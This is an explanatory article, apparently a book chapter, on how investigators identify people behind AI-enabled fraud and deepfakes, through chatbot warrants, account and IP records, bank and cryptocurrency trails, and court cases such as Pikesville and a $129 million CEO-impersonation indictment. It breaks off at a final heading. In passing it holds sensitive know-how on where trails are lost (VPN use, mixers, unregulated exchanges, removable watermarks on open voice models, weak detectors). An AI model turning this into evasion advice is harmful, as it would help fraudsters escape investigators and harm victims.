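In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data (Brewster, 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). A court in Maine had unsealed it the week before. The case concerned child abuse websites, but this kind of warrant could work just as well for fraud.

Federal agents from Homeland Security Investigations had spent a year trying to identify the sites' administrator. In chats with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Gizmodo notes that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes, but the agents wanted them because they could lead to the administrator's ChatGPT account.

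This search is easier than matching a voicemail to 50 million clips, because the agents had the exact text. A chatbot rarely words a long reply the same way twice, so a long reply will almost certainly match only one account.

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a case in which the government asked OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's other conversations, the names and addresses associated with the account, and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government arrested a suspect, who had not been convicted at that point.

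The published facts don't establish that ChatGPT data identified the administrator, although the headline of heise's *Precedent* says it did. The spreadsheet might have contained a real name and a working card number, or only a throwaway e-mail address. The agents had also been talking to the administrator undercover, and could have identified the suspect from those conversations without OpenAI's data.

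Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow because it sought one user and gave ample reason to suspect that user. But if OpenAI can find the one account that received a particular reply, it can presumably also list every account that typed a particular sentence, and a search for a short, common prompt could return many innocent people. OpenAI's policy requires investigators to identify accounts unambiguously, which should rule out a broad search, but it isn't clear how the company would respond if a judge approved one. OpenAI hasn't published how far back it can search. Until 26 September 2025, a court order required it to keep consumer chats indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), so a search might not reach as far back today.

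In the roofing case, the detective has the e-mail with the bank details. If the offender had ChatGPT write it and sent it unchanged, the detective could use a warrant to ask OpenAI which account produced the text. The detective would first need a reason to think ChatGPT wrote the e-mail, rather than another chatbot or the offender, and even a little editing would make the match less certain.

The FBI has since used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn explains that the agents already knew who the suspect was and could tell xAI which account they wanted. The warrant is sealed, so its legal basis isn't public, but Pfefferkorn takes its use as a sign that federal agencies believe they need a warrant for prompts. xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

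Such requests are becoming much more common. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, and its transparency page lists many times more for the first half of 2026. After the Maine warrant became public, the former federal prosecutor Damien Diggs predicted "a lot more warrants" like it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

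The totals are still small for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. OpenAI groups the requests by the type of data sought, not the crime under investigation, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned fraud.

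## From an account to a person: e-mail, social-media and device records

In the roofing case, the bank details arrived by e-mail, and the detective can subpoena the sender's account records without knowing whether AI was involved. Those records will describe the account, but a prosecutor has to show who was using it. Investigations that begin with a phone call, a voice clone or a chatbot prompt must all eventually make this link between an account and a person.

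### Link by link

Suppose somebody opened the account on 2 March, four days before the call, in the name of Dana Whitlock. A federal affidavit that the Department of Justice published in an unrelated case shows that Google can supply the name on an account, a phone number with the date Google verified it, other e-mail addresses, and the IP address and time of logins. The name may be invented, so it is useful mainly if it also appears elsewhere, for example on the account that placed the call.

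The recovery phone number, which helps a user who has lost the password to get back in, is better evidence. To verify a number, a company normally sends a code to the phone for the user to type in. A verified number shows that the user could read that phone's messages at the time. If the number is unverified, it shows only that the user knew it, and an offender could enter the number of somebody they dislike. The detective also has to ask the carrier who had the number on 2 March, since carriers reissue numbers that customers give up. A recovery e-mail address works similarly, and often leads to an older account that the offender opened before they had anything to hide.

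The next step is to ask the internet provider which customer was using the login address. Suppose the log shows a login at 19:47 UTC on 6 March, which was 14:47 in Ohio, five minutes before the voicemail. If the detective mistakenly asks about 19:47 Ohio time, the provider will look up whoever had the address five hours later, who may be a different customer. Even the right time may not identify one customer, because providers, especially mobile ones, often put many customers behind one public address and tell them apart by a port number, a second number attached to each connection. If 500 customers shared the address and the e-mail company didn't record the port, the provider can only supply all 500 names.

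The user may also have connected through a VPN, a relay service that replaces the user's address with its own. The address then leads to the VPN company, which may keep no logs. But people forget to switch a VPN on, and a single login without it can reveal the user's own connection. Investigators therefore ask for the whole login history, not just the records from the day of the crime.

The internet provider's customer record gives the name and street address of whoever pays the bill. That person may be the offender, live with the offender, or have given a neighbour the Wi-Fi password. The record justifies a closer look at the household but is not by itself a good reason to arrest the customer.

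With a search warrant, the detective can look at the phones and computers in the house. A device can show that its user was signed in to the account, searched for cloning tools and saved the finished recording. This evidence is usually the most persuasive link, because it can tie the account, the AI tool and the money to a single device that one person carries. It can mislead if several people use the device or if malware lets an outsider control it, and investigators may be unable to unlock the device.

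When the records leave several possible people, motive and opportunity help investigators choose among them. Motive is weak evidence in a fraud, since almost anyone might want $38,500. It is much more useful when the offender wants to hurt a particular person, because the victim can often say who might want to do that.

In a Houston case from August 2025, investigators used phone and IP records together to trace fake TikTok accounts that impersonated an influencer and posted sexual deepfakes of her. KPRC's *Houston business owner accused of impersonating influencer and creating deepfake sexual content* (2025) reports that they subpoenaed account, phone, e-mail and IP records. The phone number behind one fake account belonged to the owner of a gun store, and the IP address belonged to the store. The IP address could have pointed to any employee, or to a customer on the store's Wi-Fi, but the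 phone number narrowed it to the owner. The victim also said he had told her he was in love with her. Deputies say he admitted making the deepfakes and the accounts, according to KTRK's *Northwest Houston gun store owner arrested for deepfake nudes of TikTok influencer*. He was charged with online impersonation, a felony, and with a misdemeanor over the deepfakes. The store's statement stressed that he was innocent until proven guilty.

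### Pikesville High School

Around 10 pm on 16 January 2024, three employees of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, received an e-mail from an unfamiliar address with an audio recording attached. In it, a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, insulted Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. The recording was on social media about half an hour later. The school system removed Eiswert from the school, and he needed a police presence at his home because of threats.

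Eiswert told detectives the next day that he had never said those things, that he believed somebody had used AI, and that he suspected the athletic director, Dazhon Darien. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that Eiswert had talked to Darien about not renewing Darien's contract. Eiswert had also started an inquiry into a payment of about $1,900 that Darien had authorised to his roommate, a coach at the school.

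Motive would not have identified the person responsible. The three recipients were Darien and two physical education teachers whom the police described as his friends. One of the teachers told detectives that she too was having professional problems with Eiswert and was leaving. She had forwarded the clip to news organisations and to a student who she knew would spread it quickly. Darien appeared to be just another recipient, and his nickname, DJ, was among the names mentioned in the recording. Anyone judging by conduct alone might have suspected the teacher first. But the account records pointed to Darien, and the police had not charged the teacher by the time of his arrest.

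Price (2024), in *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal*, draws on the 17-page charging document against the athletic director, Darien. Over two months, detectives subpoenaed Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. They traced the sender's account to an internet address in the name of Darien's grandmother and found that its recovery phone number was in Darien's own name. Hoodline's *Ex-Pikesville High Athletic Director Sentenced for Disrupting School Operations* (2025) reports that the sender used the alias TJ Foust, which investigators connected to Darien's phone number and to the grandmother's home in Los Angeles. The internet record alone led to a relative, but Darien was connected to both the internet record and the phone record.

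The school's network supplied weaker evidence. An IT employee searched Darien's activity on it and found that he had accessed OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 18 December, 19 December and 15 January, the day before the e-mail. The timing of the last visit is suggestive, but a chatbot could at most have helped with the script, and teachers have many ordinary reasons to use one. The police don't seem to have compared Darien's use with that of other staff. According to Michigan Public (2024), they dated the scheme to January, so the two December visits came before it began.

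The police also consulted two experts on the audio. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that somebody had then added background noise to make it more realistic. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that somebody had spliced several recordings together, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation. Other experts had told The Banner in March that there was overwhelming evidence of AI, though they couldn't be completely sure. This evidence supported Eiswert's denial but didn't implicate Darien, who told detectives that he had nothing to do with the recording and didn't recognise the e-mail address.

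Officers arrested him on 25 April 2024 as he was boarding a flight to Houston. They had stopped him over how he had packed a gun in his luggage, then found there was a warrant for him.

Police also had a search warrant for his phone, but couldn't get into it for nine months, so even if they seized it on the day the clip spread, they opened it no earlier than October, almost six months after the arrest. According to the statement of facts that a prosecutor later read in court, detectives learned that Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website and bought a subscription. He had also uploaded a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account.

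For the voice sample, he had used a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. This is perhaps the most damaging detail in the case because very few people could have had that recording, whereas an offender could clone a celebrity's voice, or a roofer's, from public videos.

Hoodline, citing court documents reported by a local TV station, says the purchase of the cloning software was traced to Darien's home IP address and PayPal account. Such a payment record can connect a voice vendor's customer to a real person. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the record came from the cloning company, PayPal or Darien's own devices. Price's account of the charging document mentions no cloning website, so the police seem to have made their case for an arrest without evidence from one.

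On 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor, disturbing school operations, and received four months in jail. With an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors could prove the case but doesn't admit guilt. According to Newsday, the original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. Darien told the judge he was taking responsibility "for my part". Since there was no trial, his lawyers never cross-examined anyone about the phone number, the grandmother's address or the audio.

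Darien was later imprisoned for a separate crime. After his arrest over the recording, law enforcement found evidence of sexual crimes against children. He pleaded guilty in federal court to one count of sexual exploitation of a child (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*). In November 2026 he received a sentence of about two decades (WCBM, 2026, *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes*).

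### The Take It Down Act arrests

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 20 May 2026 federal agents arrested two men under the Act: Arturo Hernandez, 20, in Bedias, Texas, and Cornelius Shannon, 51, in New Jersey. Prosecutors in Brooklyn announced the cases together, but the two men seem to have had no connection. Both are presumed innocent.

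Hernandez is accused of publishing about 113 albums of AI-made sexual images of about 50 identifiable women, including public figures and people he knew, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). The albums, in which ordinary pictures of the women changed into sexual ones, had nearly a million views. FindLaw reports that the complaint details 57 images or videos of nine victims.

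He used anonymous e-mail addresses and account names, but the account names resembled one another. One of the e-mail addresses connected with the uploads also appeared on an Instagram account where he gave his real name. The FBI matched an IP address used for posting to the town where he had gone to high school. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) also cites location data, PayPal and Apple records, and an image saved on Instagram that was later used to make a fake with more than 36,000 views.

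Some of these links are much stronger than others. Anybody can copy a username, and an IP address that leads only to a town fits everyone in it. The shared e-mail address is stronger evidence, though someone trying to frame Hernandez could in principle have put it on a page in his name. The saved image is harder to explain that way, because other users can't normally see what a person saves on Instagram. If the account was his, the image ties his private activity to a particular fake. PayPal records may also help, since payment companies usually have to check who their customers are.

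Prosecutors accuse Shannon of publishing at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women. Fortune, citing the complaint, reports at least 240 albums of politicians, musicians and singers, which may be a subset. His case was apparently simpler. According to Tech Newsday, the account's profile picture was a photograph of him, and FBI agents compared it with driver's licence records and surveillance photos.

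A face match identifies the person in a picture, but romance scammers often use strangers' photographs as profile pictures, so the photograph alone would be weak evidence of who runs the account. It is more useful as a lead, because it gives agents a name, and they can then check whether that person's internet connection, phone and payments fit the account. Reports of the complaint don't explain how the agents came to compare the picture with Shannon's records.

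In late May both cases were at the complaint stage, and Shannon was expected to be released after his first court appearance, according to Hoodline's *Brooklyn Feds Bust Jersey, Texas Duo In AI Deepfake Porn Scandal* (2026). No plea or verdict seems to have been reported since. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years for crimes that also included threats of violence. Investigators found over 3,000 abuse images on his devices, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

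### Why the AI company's records may not have mattered

The reported evidence against Hernandez and Shannon includes nothing from the company whose software made the images. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't name an AI tool, and the AI Incident Database (2026) lists the developers in the Hernandez case only as "Deepfake technology developers". Prosecutors may have more evidence, because a criminal complaint only has to show probable cause, but they evidently didn't need an AI company's logs to get the arrests.

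This is partly because the Act punishes publishing the images. The most important question is therefore who controlled the account that posted them, and who typed the prompts matters much less. Whoever ran the account attributed to Hernandez also claimed the images as their own work, writing "All fakes are mine", according to KTRK's *Texas man accused of taking photos of women he knows* (2026).

It also helped that both accounts had been posting for about a year. Someone who uploads more than a hundred albums has to log in many times, and could forget the VPN or reuse a name at any login. The offender in the roofing case needed only one e-mail, sent from an account four days old. That account's records might show only two or three logins and an invented name, so the detective would need a generation log far more than the FBI did.

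The cases that reach court are also a biased sample. Hernandez's alleged mistakes are public because they led to an arrest, and an offender who made none is unlikely to appear in a court filing. These cases are good evidence that ordinary account records can be enough to identify someone, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### When the records lead to the wrong person

Accurate records can lead to an innocent person, as Microsoft found when its logs pointed to customers whose access keys thieves had stolen. The Pikesville and Houston cases both included an internet address in someone else's name, a grandmother's in the first and a business's in the second. If investigators had stopped there, they would have suspected someone who was only connected to the real suspect.

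A hijacked account is especially misleading because its records agree with one another. If a thief takes over a woman's e-mail account, the name, the recovery phone and the saved card will all lead to her. Because all three come from the same account, one theft explains them all. The login history is the best place to look for signs of a takeover. It might show years of logins from her home, then a new device, a changed password and an unfamiliar IP address on the day of the fraud. A phone record and an internet record from two unrelated companies support each other better, because one theft is less likely to explain both.

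Someone trying to frame another person has a harder task than a thief, at least if investigators check more than the obvious details. Using the victim's name and photograph and entering the victim's phone number is easy, but it is much harder to pass the verification check on that number, log in from a relative's house and put the right searches on a locked phone. For each record, investigators can ask who else could have produced it. In the Pikesville case, a framer would have needed a recording of a private conversation in the principal's office as well as access to Darien's accounts.

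No defendant in these cases is known to have been wrongly identified. The documented false accusation at Pikesville was against Eiswert, and it came from the fake recording itself. He denied the remarks immediately and named Darien on the first day, but the arrest came 99 days after the clip appeared. During that time, the head of his union was the only official to suggest publicly that the recording was AI-generated. Teachers who believed it was real feared that somebody had hidden recording devices in the building.

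The recording also harmed the vice principal, Kathy Albert. The voice seems to address someone called Kathy, and many listeners assumed this was Albert. She told the police that the conversation never took place. She has since sued, blaming Darien for the backlash and the school system for her emotional distress, according to The Banner. Eiswert also sued the school system, and settled. By the time of Darien's plea, Eiswert was the principal of a middle school.

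## Following the money

A fraudster can invent a name, display somebody else's number and copy a voice, but the stolen money has to reach a real account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a person who collects it. If it was sent by bank transfer, the victim's bank knows from the start which account it went to. That account is usually a better lead than the call or the voice, and investigators can follow it even if nobody saved a recording.

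Bank records also last much longer than most of the others, so investigators can return to old transfers. US banks generally have to keep transfer records for five years, and a customer's identity details for five years after the account closes, whereas some voice vendors keep audio for a week. In July 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against two people in New York, Zhuoying Chen and Haojie Zhang, over conduct between 2020 and 2022. Prosecutors allege they ran a network of more than a dozen people that moved at least $43 million from investment scams to China, according to SC Media's *2 charged in New York for laundering $43 million from investment scams* (2026). The charges are unproven and don't involve AI, but a scam that uses a cloned voice needs the same kind of accounts.

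### From the bookkeeper's bank to a passport scan

Suppose the roofing firm's bookkeeper wired the $38,500 at 15:40 on Friday 6 March, 48 minutes after the voicemail. The firm's bank has a record of the time, the amount, the receiving bank and the account number. The payee's name on that record may be wrong, because the bookkeeper typed the new supplier's name and the account belongs to the student who answered the advertisement. Under US commercial law, the receiving bank can usually rely on the account number alone unless it knows the name and number don't match.

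Before the student's bank opened the account, it had to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a Social Security number, and verify who the customer was. The detective can subpoena this identity file and the account statements. The file is a much more reliable record of identity than the sign-up details at a voice vendor that asks for an e-mail address and a password.

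The statements show the student kept 5%, or $1,925, and at 16:30 sent the other $36,575 to a small company's account at a second bank. When the company opened that account, the bank would normally have had to ask who controlled the company and who owned at least a quarter of it. The company's statements might show similar payments from four other students. The police could trace those payments back to victims who haven't reported anything yet, perhaps among the nine other firms that received messages from the same e-mail account.

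On Friday evening the company sends the money to a cryptocurrency exchange, a business that swaps ordinary money for digital coins. There the company buys a stablecoin, whose issuer tries to keep each coin worth one dollar, and moves the coins to an address outside the exchange. An address works a little like an account number, except that no company needs to know who controls it. But a ledger called a blockchain records every transfer between addresses, and anybody can read it without a subpoena. The detective can see that the coins moved to a second address at 21:05 and to a third early on Sunday.

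The third address belongs to another exchange. Investigators can often recognise such an address because exchanges regularly move customers' deposits into a few large addresses, which tracing companies have labelled. Exchanges also commonly give each customer a separate deposit address, so this exchange can look up which customer received the coins. If it checks customers' identities, its file on that customer may contain a passport scan, a photograph, login IP addresses and the bank account that received the proceeds.

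The detective has had to get records from the student's bank, the company's bank and two exchanges. If each takes three weeks to answer, and the detective needs each answer before making the next request, retracing what the offender did in a weekend takes twelve weeks. Some tools shorten this. In a money-laundering investigation, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, can ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they have an account in a particular name, but the detective needs the name first.

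Payment apps leave a similar trail. The app company knows which bank account or card each user has linked, and may know which phone they used to send the money. It can't tell whether the user was paying on somebody else's behalf, as Steve Kramer's father did when he paid the maker of the fake Biden recording through Venmo.

### Money mules, shell companies and unregulated exchanges

The first person identified from payment records is often a money mule. Some mules know they are moving stolen money and take a cut. Others think they have a job, or are doing a favour for somebody they met online, who may be defrauding them too. Mules are easy to find and often know little about the organisers, but their phones may contain messages from the recruiter, which lead to another account with its own login records. A mule who cooperates can therefore help the investigation more than the account statements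 do.

Offenders also use shell companies, which have legal papers but little or no real business. A roofing firm's payment to a company looks more ordinary than one to a student, and a company can receive large sums with less explanation. The registered owner may be a stand-in. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register, so investigators depend more on the information the bank collected. Chen and Zhang's alleged network used about 140 bank accounts in the names of 45 shell companies. The average was about $307,000 per account, so closing one would have done little to interrupt the business.

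An identity file can also be false from the start, and AI has made that easier. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. At least 20 times, it had used deepfakes to get past software that compares a customer's face with the card. The police arrested six people. A detective who subpoenaed the records of one of those accounts would have received the card owner's details, much as tracing a spoofed number leads to the number's owner.

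Investigators most often lose the trail of cryptocurrency at exchanges that don't check identities or don't answer the police. An exchange pools its customers' coins, so the public ledger shows coins going in and other coins coming out, but only the exchange's records show which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Mixers, services that combine many people's coins and pay them out again, are designed to hide the same link. Investigators can still compare times and amounts. If $36,400 goes in at 02:10 and $36,200 comes out at 02:40, the match is some evidence of a link if few people are using the service, but almost none if thousands are.

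An offshore bank can also slow investigators, but it doesn't always stop them. In October 2026, a California court arraigned Zheng Zhao over a cryptocurrency scam that allegedly moved more than $36.9 million through one account in the Bahamas, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese national faces US charges over $36.9 million crypto scam* (2026). Eight alleged co-conspirators had already pleaded guilty. The case against Zhao is unproven and isn't known to involve AI.

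### The first 72 hours

A wire transfer is normally final once the receiving bank has accepted it. Although the roofing firm was deceived, it authorised the payment, so its bank can ask for the money back but can't simply take it.

The FBI tries to freeze such payments through a procedure it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. Its staff contact the receiving bank directly for domestic transfers, or go through authorities abroad if the money has left the country. Its published conditions for international wires have been a transfer of at least $50,000, a recall notice from the sending bank, and a report within 72 hours.

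The roofing firm could easily meet the deadline and still be too late to recover the money. If the bookkeeper discovers the fraud at 9:30 on Monday morning, fewer than 66 hours have passed since the wire, but the money left the student's account 65 hours ago. Freezing that account would catch the commission at most, and freezing the company's account might catch another victim's money. It may still be possible to block the coins, because some stablecoin issuers can do this at a particular address when the police ask. But the detective would need the address, and the exchange that has it requires a legal request before disclosing it.

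Quick reports fairly often get money frozen. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 counted 3,020 cases in which its staff started the procedure. These cases involved $848.4 million, and banks put a hold on $561.6 million, or 66%. That rate mostly reflects victims who noticed early and paid through a bank that could still act. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses that year, so the frozen money was only about 3% of the total, and a hold doesn't by itself return the money to its owner.

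Much larger sums go through scams that take weeks or months to come to light. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, according to SC Media's account of the FBI's latest report. A 72-hour deadline does little for someone who has been sending money for six months and thinks the investment is doing well. The FBI has therefore started looking for victims who don't yet know they are being defrauded. By April 2026 its Operation Level Up had alerted nearly 9,000 people and prevented an estimated $562 million in losses, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested*. That is about $62,000 a person. The estimate covers money people would otherwise have sent and includes none that the FBI recovered.

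The FBI's separate count of AI-related losses, $893 million for 2025, overlaps with categories such as investment fraud. The bureau doesn't seem to publish how much money is recovered in AI cases. There is little reason to expect the recovery rate to differ from that of other fraud, since banks freeze accounts the same way whether the caller's voice was real or synthetic.

### The $129 million indictment

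On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and stealing about $129 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. None of the three has been convicted. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit didn't immediately reply to the Associated Press, and it wasn't clear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

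The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group targeted thousands of companies and often approached their accounting departments. An employee would get an e-mail that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. In a phone or video call that followed, AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The caller then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and gave the wire instructions.

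The second impostor probably made the scheme much more convincing by giving employees who doubted the chief executive's request someone else to check it with. Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

The indictment lists six losses.

| Victim | Loss |
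|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The rest came from victims whom prosecutors haven't described publicly.

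In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer to impostors, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment (Edelson, 2026, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*). Failed attempts like this can be as useful to investigators as successful ones. The employee still had the impostors' messages and the details of the receiving account, and investigators could ask the bank who had opened it.

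The money went to accounts in nine countries: Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) takes that list from the prosecutors' release. Members of the group then allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency and shared it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* reports that other people, whom prosecutors haven't identified, controlled the receiving accounts. They may have been mules, owners of shell companies or full partners, but the published reports don't establish which.

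Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds. Hazan allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994, had laundered over $400 million in the previous three years, and was "number one all over the world". The boast is weak evidence of the amount, because a launderer looking for clients has reason to exaggerate. If it is true, he handled more than three times the amount allegedly stolen in this scheme, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. His one earlier conviction, in 2008, was for conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

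Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the press coverage of the indictment explains how investigators identified the three men, though some of the allegations hint at the evidence. To quote Hazan's boasts, investigators must have had his messages, a recording or a witness. Nicknames such as "Superman Cash" and "Impossible Mission" could well come from chat accounts or someone's contact list. The script implies that investigators found a sheet of paper or a photograph of one. If police found it when they arrested Soall, it supported the case against him but can't have led them to him.

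Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and British police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. Evidence from one arrest may have led to the next, or the police may have been waiting for the men to travel, since Hazan lives in Israel and Sheetrit lives in Israel and the United Arab Emirates. All three are awaiting decisions on extradition to the United States.

Two of the three men are accused mainly of handling the money, so investigators may have found them by following it, but an informant or a seized phone could also have led to them. Prosecutors haven't named the AI tools, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a voice vendor's logs played any part. Bot Mutiny points out that prosecutors also haven't said whether they recovered any of the $129 million. The FBI is asking other companies that may have been victims to come forward (Greig, 2026, *CEO-spoofing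 scammers indicted for using AI*), and each one that does can give investigators another account number.

### Collecting in person: the Greek ring

Some offenders avoid banks and send someone to the victim's home. In September 2026, Greek police said they had broken up a group that cloned the voices of victims' relatives, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026, in Greek). Members also posed as staff of the electricity network, mobile phone companies and fibre-optic installers. Police said the group had managers, callers who found and deceived victims, and collectors who picked up the cash and valuables.

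Police arrested two alleged collectors, aged 23 and 25, in Nea Ionia, a suburb of Athens, just after the pair had taken valuables worth €30,000 from a victim's home. The case file covers four other people, three of whom police had already identified. All are accused, and none has been convicted.

Arresting somebody who is carrying the victim's jewellery removes most of the doubt about who took it, because the police do not have to work out who was using a shared IP address or a stolen identity card. But they do have to be in the right street at the right time. The police have said only that they used earlier intelligence about the group, which had been active since at least the beginning of July. That intelligence might have come from phone records, a previous victim or an informant.

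Cash and jewellery also make the total harder to establish. The police have tied the group to just over €120,000, but estimate that it took more than €1 million. If the victims had paid by bank transfer, the police could look for the unidentified ones in bank statements, but with cash and jewellery they mostly have to find the property or wait for people to come forward. The collector does much the same job as a money mule, and the callers and managers can still work from anywhere with a phone.

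### The Mexican family

In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested five people: a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. They are suspected of extorting judges, governors and employees of the presidency by cloning their voices, according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). The security ministry said the scheme had brought in "substantial amounts of money". It isn't publicly clear how investigators identified the suspects or how the money moved.

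Investigators can have a better chance of following the money in extortion cases than in fraud cases, because the victim may know about the crime while the offender is still waiting to be paid. Police can then mark the money, watch the handover or have the receiving bank ready to freeze the account. No published source shows that Mexican investigators did any of this. A family that collects its own payments needs fewer outsiders who might talk, but each payment goes to someone close to the person in charge.

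### Arup's fifteen transfers

The best-known fake video meeting shows how little the receiving accounts can sometimes reveal. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message but was reassured by the familiar faces. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

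The police had several advantages. All five accounts were in their own city, and each should have had an identity file. The transfers averaged more than $1.6 million, and sums that large are hard to move on without showing up in someone's bank statements. But about a week passed between the first contact and the discovery, and by then the earliest money could have gone through several more accounts.

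Hong Kong police had made no arrests in the Arup case when they described it in February 2024. The six arrests they announced at the same time concerned the stolen identity cards, and some later accounts confuse the two. No organiser of the Arup fraud seems to have been publicly named or charged since. The police may know more than they have published, and may have questioned the account holders. But if the account holders were mules, or had opened the accounts with other people's documents, police might not have learned any organiser's name even from complete identity records for all five accounts.

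## When the model runs on the criminal's own computer

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computer. Someone who clones a voice this way doesn't need an account, so no AI company has their sign-up e-mail, card number or login address. The script and the audio stay on the offender's own disk, so the police have no company to serve with a warrant for them. A stolen payment still leaves bank records, whatever software the offender used.

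If the offender in the roofing case ran the voice model on their own computer, the detective could ask one voice vendor after another to search its logs. Every search would find either nothing or an innocent customer whose clip sounds similar. The detective also wouldn't know when to stop, because a vendor can overlook a clip that its own system made.

A few company records may remain. The site that hosted the model may have logged the offender's download, but thousands of other people may have downloaded the same files, often without an account. If the offender's computer was too slow, they may have rented a more powerful one by the hour. The rental company then has a payment method and the IP addresses used to log in, though perhaps no record of what its customer ran. These records are little use for finding a suspect but can support a case against someone already identified.

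### How good the open models are

One measure of a cloned voice is how often software mistakes it for a real one. In July 2026 Aastha Sharma and Guangjing Wang of the University of South Florida published VoxENES 2026, a benchmark that tested eight detectors on 53,628 clips. The clips came from ten speech systems in two languages, under ten kinds of processing. *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, Bhatia's article for a company that sells detection software, reports that the best detector had an equal error rate of about 29%. This means that at the threshold where both error rates are equal, it misses about 29% of the fakes and wrongly flags about 29% of the genuine clips. Five of the eight detectors did about as well as chance.

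The detectors had most trouble with voice changers, and none had an error rate below 41% on Seed-VC, which anyone can download.

These results seem at odds with Neural Defend's near-perfect score on another benchmark. The most likely explanation is that detectors do well on the kinds of fake they were trained on and badly on newer ones. VoxENES also doesn't measure how convincing a clone is to somebody who knows the speaker, because people and software rely on different cues. But an offender rarely needs the best possible clone. The roofing firm's voicemail lasted half a minute, and a phone line hides many flaws.

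### VibeVoice

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open research model that could copy a voice from a short sample and generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. In early September Microsoft removed the code that generated the speech, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It didn't say how they had used it.

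The withdrawal ended Microsoft's own distribution of the code and probably put off some casual users, who now had to find an unofficial copy and trust whoever had posted it. But Microsoft couldn't recall the copies people already had. The model's licence lets anyone copy, change and republish it, and users had already done so.

When a voice vendor discovers a scam, it can close the account and keep the records for the police. Microsoft also had no customer account to close. It knew that people were misusing VibeVoice, presumably because some had posted or described the results, but it had no log linking a particular clip to a particular user.

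Microsoft had built two marks into the model's output, a hidden watermark and an audible notice that AI had generated the speech. A customer can't stop a vendor from adding a watermark on its own servers, but an open model runs on the user's computer, where the user can change the program that adds it. Developers can instead train a model to include the mark in everything it produces, but further training can weaken the mark. A default watermark is still worth having, because many users won't bother to remove it. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, because everyone who downloads the same files gets the same mark.

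### The Taipei romance ring

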